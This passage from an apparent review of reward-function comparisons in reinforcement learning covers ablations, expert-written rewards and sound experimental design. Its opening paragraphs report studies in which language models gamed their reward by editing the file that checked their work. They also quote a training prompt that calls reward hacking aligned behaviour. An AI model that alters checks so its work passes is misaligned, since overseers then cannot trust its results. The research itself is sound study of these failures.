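*Countdown-Code* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression, but the models could also pass by changing the file that checked their work. When an added instruction pointed to this loophole, both models exploited it almost 100% of the time by the end of training. They almost stopped cheating when tested without the instruction.

The reward favoured cheating throughout training, so the wording of the prompt shaped what the models learned from that reward. But this result compares the same trained models under two prompts. Measuring how much the instruction changed what the models learned also requires models trained on the same reward without the instruction. The trained models could still cheat, and a user's prompt that resembled the training instruction might bring the behaviour back.

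A prompt can encourage reward hacking as well as permit it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used two training prompts that listed possible exploits, such as making a program exit before its tests run. One of them asked the model to use these exploits to help find weaknesses in the training environments, and added: "Reward hacking is considered helpful, aligned behavior in this case." Training the model on artificial documents to change its beliefs did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns to exploit its rewards also starts to behave badly in unrelated situations.

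A designer can also vary the reward to match the instruction, as in goal-conditioned learning. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model on mathematics problems with penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10, and stated the current penalty in each prompt. The model's abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with a 34-point difference among separate models trained with fixed penalties. A model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, did slightly better than the model whose prompts stated the penalty. This suggests that the model with varying penalties learned mostly from their average and made little use of the number in the prompt.

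## What can a comparison of reward functions show, and what can it not?

Researchers usually study the form of a reward with a reward ablation. They change or remove part of the reward, train new agents and compare the results. These results are hard to interpret, mainly because they can depend on the learning algorithm as much as on the reward, and because two agents can behave differently even when the same behaviour would be best under both rewards.

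### Rankings that change with the settings

Booth and colleagues studied the first difficulty in Hungry Thirsty, the grid world that they also gave to 30 experts. The food and the water are in different corners. On each step the agent moves, eats or drinks, and it has a 1 in 10 chance of becoming thirsty and staying thirsty until it drinks. It can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty, and it is hungry again after any step without eating. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the task metric is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry.

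A reward function for this task has four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not thirsty. Booth and colleagues chose each number from a list of nine values between −1 and 1. They removed some reward functions that clearly encoded the wrong task, which left 5,196. They trained 10 agents on each with Q-learning and ranked the reward functions by how many steps the agents were fed during all of training. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the reward functions again.

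The researchers also compared Q-learning with three algorithms that use neural networks: DDQN, PPO and A2C. These take much longer to train, so the researchers used only 107 reward functions, all written by experts. Each encoded the task correctly in at least the easier layouts.

The table compares the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings have the same order, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

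| Settings compared | Reward functions | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factors of 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factors of 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rates of 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
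| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

If we ignore ties, a tau of 0.12 means that two rankings put 56% of pairs in the same order, compared with the 50% expected from unrelated rankings. A designer who finds that one reward beats another at a discount factor of 0.8 therefore learns very little about which is better at 0.5.

One reward function gave 0.1 for being fed and not thirsty and −1 otherwise. Agents were fed on about 47 of the 200 steps in an average training episode with a discount factor of 0.8, but on about 6 with a discount factor of 0.99. A possible reason is that a penalty of 1 on nearly every step adds up to about −5 with the first discount factor and −100 with the second. An agent whose estimates start near zero needs much more experience to learn values as low as −100.

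The low correlations may exaggerate how much the settings matter. Random variation between training runs also lowers tau, so even two rankings made with identical settings wouldn't agree perfectly. Comparing two such rankings would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

Some of the differences are certainly real, because Booth and colleagues repeated the most extreme cases with new runs. In one case, agents trained with DDQN were originally fed for about 46 steps per episode, and agents trained with A2C for almost none. In 30 new runs, the averages were about 28 and 3. The gap was still large, though smaller, as expected when the original was selected as the largest of many.

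The best reward also depended on the settings. In 16 of 18 tests, the best reward for one Q-learning setting did significantly better in that setting than a reward that ranked near the top in another. For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the task metric itself, which is 1 when the agent is fed and 0 when it is hungry.

### Why the experts' rewards failed

The 30 experts, most of them doctoral students, each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. They tried about four reward functions each, and 97% added some form of shaping, although all the available algorithms could learn from the task metric alone.

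Booth and colleagues checked each submitted reward by calculating its optimal policy and comparing that policy's score with the best possible score. With the food and water in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards encoded the task. With opposite corners, only 47% did, and they classed the other 53% as invalid. The distance matters because the agent can become thirsty on the way to the food. In the smaller grid, the food is 3 steps from the water in the easiest layout and 9 in the hardest. An agent that leaves the water has a 73% chance of walking 3 steps without becoming thirsty, but only a 39% chance of walking 9.

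This supports the idea in *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) that an agent should treat a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. A reward that works in the easy layout is good evidence of what the designer wanted there, but the agent shouldn't take it literally in the hard layout.

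The invalid rewards arose mainly because experts scored how good each state was and forgot that rewards add up. In their comments while working, 83% ranked the states this way, and only 30% mentioned accumulation. One participant reasoned that being fed and not thirsty was best, being hungry and thirsty was worst, and quenching thirst mattered more than eating. This participant set the rewards at 1 for fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, and −1 for hungry and thirsty.

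This is a reasonable ranking of states, but it can make drinking for ever the optimal policy. Suppose the food is 9 steps from the water. Even if the agent reaches the food without becoming thirsty, it can eat for only about 9 steps on average before it becomes thirsty and has to return, and it loses 1 per step on the way back. The average reward for the trip is roughly 0.1 per step, whereas an agent that stays at the water and drinks averages at least 0.17.

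Another participant warned that an agent "would rather accumulate positive rewards at the water instead of searching for food". The same participant still submitted a reward of 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, which was invalid in the hardest layout.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows in theory that even slightly confusing means with ends can lead to severe misalignment. An environment is vulnerable if the agent can't often be in high-reward states but can often be in useful states with much lower rewards. Hungry Thirsty fits this description because drinking lets the agent eat, and the agent can drink far more often than it can eat.

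The evidence that experts overfitted their rewards is weaker. Booth and colleagues retrained agents on all the rewards written by the 22 experts who had tried several and submitted one that was valid in the easiest layout. They used DDQN, PPO and A2C with standard settings. For 15 of the 22 experts, a reward they had abandoned did clearly better than the one they submitted with at least one algorithm.

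By the paper's definition, a reward is overfitted only if it also does better than the alternative in the setting where its designer chose it. The test didn't check this, because it discarded the experts' own algorithms and settings. Some of the 15 experts may therefore have chosen a worse reward rather than an overfitted one.

### Evidence from other tasks

Booth and colleagues list their use of a single environment as a limitation. The closest later test is in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024), by Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues, who trained PPO agents to land a simulated spacecraft. They varied one reward weight and one algorithm setting together, testing each pair on a 100-by-100 grid of values with 10 runs per combination. The best weight for distance from the landing pad depended strongly on the algorithm's settings. The best weight for speed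 depended on them less, and the best weight for tilting hardly at all. Some weights gave poor results regardless of the settings.

They also used an automatic search to tune rewards and algorithms on four tasks. For a simulated humanoid robot trained with an algorithm called SAC, the score was 3,273 without tuning, 4,881 after tuning only the algorithm's settings, 5,284 after tuning only the reward weights, and 6,033 after tuning both. For a simpler four-legged robot, tuning both was no better than tuning the algorithm's settings alone. Rewards and algorithm settings therefore interact outside Hungry Thirsty too. But the experiment didn't rank a fixed set of rewards under different algorithms, so it doesn't show whether those rankings are usually unrelated.

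Two further studies tested whether people choose better rewards when they can check them without training an agent. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proposed a score that uses Kendall's tau to compare a person's ranking of behaviours with a ranking of the same behaviours by return.

For example, suppose a self-driving car gets a return of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, but most people would rank it below. The four behaviours form six pairs, and the other five are in the right order, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. In an endless task where all the behaviours start from the same situation, potential-based shaping and positive scaling don't change the score.

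Eleven practitioners chose between pairs of rewards for Hungry Thirsty. Most of the rewards came from Booth and colleagues' data. The practitioners picked the better reward 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% of the time when they also saw the score. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), another 11 set eight reward weights for the spacecraft task. Agents trained on their rewards touched down on the pad in 63% of landings when the designer had seen the score, and in 20% when the designer had not. The groups had only six and five people, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Still, the 20% figure suggests that Hungry Thirsty is not unusually hard to write a reward for.

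### When two specifications share a perfect solution

An ablation can also mislead when the algorithm works perfectly. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) studies agents whose goals are logical formulas. A researcher might test whether part of a formula influenced an agent by removing that part, training a new agent and checking whether it behaves differently.

In his main example, an agent crosses a frozen lake. The full specification requires it to reach the goal, avoid the holes, and, if it visits an activation square, visit a reset square at some point afterward. The weakened specification leaves out the reset requirement.

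| Route to the goal, avoiding holes | Full specification | Weakened specification |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids the activation square | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Visits the activation square and then the reset square | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Visits the activation square but never resets | Not satisfied | Satisfied |

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 at the end if it has satisfied its specification. The first two routes each take eight moves and earn the maximum reward under both specifications. An agent trained on the full specification might take the second route, and one trained on the weakened specification might take the first. Since both routes are optimal for both agents, the difference may come only from how each happened to break the tie, even though it would look as if the reset requirement had taught the agent with the full specification to reset.

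Bacchiani's theorem generalises this. If anything that satisfies the full specification also satisfies the weakened one, and some policy satisfies the full one with certainty, then that policy is optimal under both, because no policy can do better than certain success. This still holds under potential-based shaping, which leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

Some of these experiments are still informative despite the theorem. If 50 agents are trained on each specification and the groups differ consistently, the change in specification must have affected training somehow, because chance is no longer a likely explanation. But the researcher can't conclude that the agents reset because the specification required it. Nor does finding no difference show that the requirement is irrelevant. If all the agents avoid the activation square, the requirement has no visible effect, but it would matter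 as soon as something pushed an agent onto that square.

To see how common such problems are, Bacchiani examined 173 published specifications containing 4,526 parts that a researcher might weaken. A program checked each change for problems, such as making the formula trivial or duplicating the effect of changing another part. Only 631 parts, or 14%, passed. These checks concern the wording of the formulas, and Bacchiani didn't train any agents on them. A part that passes can still have the problem described by the theorem.

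A valid comparison used two goals that no policy could satisfy together. One required the agent to visit the activation square and the other forbade it, and both allowed the same return on the original task. Fifty agents trained on each goal, and every agent learned the goal it was trained on. A statistical measure of the difference in where the two groups went was 0.618, while random variation between runs would rarely produce more than 0.026. The method can therefore detect an effect, but this test was easy because agents that learn contradictory goals have to behave differently. It doesn't show how to measure the influence of a less prominent requirement.

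Bacchiani's comparison of sparse and shaped rewards on the frozen lake is more informative about the form of a reward. Both rewards used the full specification and had the same optimal policies. Agents trained on either one reached the goal safely with the same return, but they behaved differently. Compared with similarly successful agents, the share of successful episodes in which the reset requirement played no part was 24 percentage points higher with the sparse reward and 17 points lower with the shaped reward. Shaping therefore changed which of several equally good solutions the agents learned. The finding held when he changed the size of the rewards and the learning algorithm, but it comes from a single small environment.

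### What a sound comparison needs

A comparison of reward functions needs a task metric separate from every reward it tests. If researchers judge all the agents by one of the rewards, they favour the agents trained on that reward. Booth and colleagues suggest that designers define the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a setting that helps the algorithm learn. Researchers can then change the second reward without changing how they measure success. When nobody can write down a metric, people can rank recorded behaviour instead.

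The rewards should also be on a comparable scale. In Booth and colleagues' clearest example of overfitting, an expert replaced the first reward in this table with the second.

| | Hungry and thirsty | Hungry, not thirsty | Fed, but thirsty | Fed, not thirsty | Steps fed per episode, with DDQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned reward | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 1 | 27.6 |
| Final reward | −5 | 15 | 5 | 100 | 0.2 |

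The final reward is close to the abandoned one multiplied by 100. Multiplying a reward by 100 doesn't change its optimal policies, but it can make a neural network's training unstable if the learning rate stays the same. Much of the drop may therefore come from the scale rather than the other changes.

A comparison also needs to use the same amount of training for each reward, and enough for the reward's benefits to appear. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranked 50 rewards for a language model after 500 training steps each. It acknowledges that this can't identify rewards whose benefits appear later, and suggests training with the best ones for 2,000 steps to see whether their order holds.

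Researchers should then repeat the comparison with several algorithms, settings and random seeds. To work out which Hungry Thirsty rewards were better, Muslimani and colleagues trained 540 agents for each reward, using three algorithms, 18 combinations of settings and 10 seeds. This is practical only for small tasks, but a few runs can be very misleading. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) found so much variation between attempts to generate a good reward that it recommends making about ten attempts. Researchers also need enough data to measure success. In Verma's work on search agents, a ranking based on 36 test questions changed when he used 500.

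A reward function that wins a large search needs a second test with new seeds, because it may have won partly by luck. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) searched for bonuses that would help agents find keys and open doors in a grid world. One search method adapted to earlier results, and the other chose candidates at random. Metoyer measured the average success rate over training, first testing every candidate with three seeds per task, then retesting the best three from each method with 10 new ones.

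| Search method | Scores in the search | Scores with new seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.707, 0.692, 0.676 | 0.587, 0.596, 0.497 |
| Random | 0.610, 0.584, 0.510 | 0.632, 0.626, 0.619 |

All three adaptive finalists scored higher than all three random ones at first, but the retest reversed the order. Luck explains why the adaptive scores fell but not why the random ones rose. Metoyer suggests that the new seeds may also have differed in difficulty.

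If an algorithm learns the reward from data, researchers should train new agents from scratch on the finished reward. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) showed in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that a learned reward can work for the agent that trained alongside it and still fail to train a new one.

The groups being compared should differ in only one way, as far as possible. In *Ecological Reinforcement Learning*, however, the one-shot reward came with a large penalty for dropping objects, and in the cleaning grid world the corrected agent had demonstrations and longer training as well as a new penalty. Other researchers also need to know exactly what the groups had in common. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined 10 papers on self-driving cars and found that only one fully described its reward function, discount factor, rules for ending an episode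 and length of time step.

Scores alone don't show what the agents did, so researchers should also record behaviour. Metoyer retrained agents on the winning adaptive reward after adding an action that let them collect its bonuses without doing anything useful. Their average success rate fell from 0.829 to 0.136, lower than the 0.286 achieved by agents with no bonuses.

Late in training, the agents pressed the new button on 7.9% of steps, less than the 14.3% expected if they had chosen among their seven actions at random. The bonuses had a maximum total per episode, and the button gave the agents nearly all of it. That probably left little to guide them towards the key and the door, and their behaviour stayed close to random.

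The same experiment shows why tests should include situations where the intended goal and its rivals lead to different behavior. Without the button, collecting the bonuses also meant solving the task. The search could not favor a reward that would still work with the button present, because it never tested any candidate under that condition. Metoyer recommends including such exploits in the environments used to select a reward, although this works only for exploits the designer can foresee.

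### A sparse and a dense reward compared

Suppose researchers want to know how shaping affects agents in a maze. One group gets only the arrival reward, and the other also gets potential-based shaping for approaching the goal. The table shows how they might set up the comparison.

| Part of the comparison | Choice |
|---|---|
| Task metric | Share of test episodes in which the agent reaches the goal in time |
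| Scale | An extra group with a larger arrival reward |
| Training | The same number of steps for each group, with regular tests along the way |
| Learners | At least two algorithms, equal effort spent tuning each reward, and new seeds for the final test |
| Behaviour | The agent's routes, its time near the goal, and how failed episodes ended |
| New situations | A moved goal, a new wall, and episodes that continue after arrival |

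The extra group is needed because shaping makes the total reward larger. In the corridor, walking straight to the goal gives a return of 0.656 with the arrival reward and 5.656 with shaping. Multiplying the arrival reward by 8.6 makes the two returns about equal. If agents with this larger reward do as well as the shaped agents, the advantage of shaping came from the scale of the reward.

A fourth group could get shaping from a potential that assigns random scores to the squares. This reward has the same optimal policies as the others and gives the agent a reward on most steps, but it contains no information about the goal. If only the distance-based shaping helps, the information about the goal matters, not just how often the agent gets a reward.

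The regular tests would show whether the sparse reward leads to worse agents or only to slower learning. The new situations would show whether agents that perform equally well in training have learned different habits, as they did on the frozen lake.

### Which conclusions the results can support

If the shaped agents do better on every test, the researchers can conclude that adding this shaping led agents to the goal more often in this maze and with these algorithms. A single comparison can also disprove a general claim. For example, Randløv and Alstrøm's circling bicycle disproved the claim that a bonus for progress always leads to progress.

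The researchers can't conclude that dense rewards are better or safer in general, because the experiment tested one example and "dense" covers everything from potential-based shaping to a bonus for standing near the goal. Metoyer similarly points out that the scores of the two winning rewards can't show which search method is better.

The effect of replacing a sparse reward with a shaped one also varies between environments. On the frozen lake, Bacchiani's agents succeeded equally well with either reward. In two larger grids from another benchmark, all 39 agents trained with shaped rewards learned to satisfy the specification, while none of the 39 trained with sparse rewards did, even in checks with up to two million training episodes.

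Results can be more stable across rewards when a study ranks something other than the rewards themselves. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) used several learned rewards to compare seven world models, which are programs that simulate an environment for training robots. The ranking of the world models stayed similar, with a correlation of up to 0.957 between the rankings from two of the rewards. However, the paper warns that the rewards might share the same bias.

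A comparison also cannot prove that an agent has the intended goal. A test can rule out a rival goal only if that goal would lead to different behaviour in the test. In the earlier lamp example, moving the lamp rules out "go to cell 5", but the agent might still be following another feature that moved with the lamp. Similarly, an agent that always avoids the activation square satisfies the reset requirement without showing that it would reset.

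A comparison may show that several rewards work. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) points out that these can reflect different views of the designer's role. In traffic control, for example, one reward might lead a system to imitate how people drive, while another might lead it to reroute drivers to shorten the average journey. Experiments can measure how each system affects traffic, but they can't show whether the designer should have the power to reroute it.
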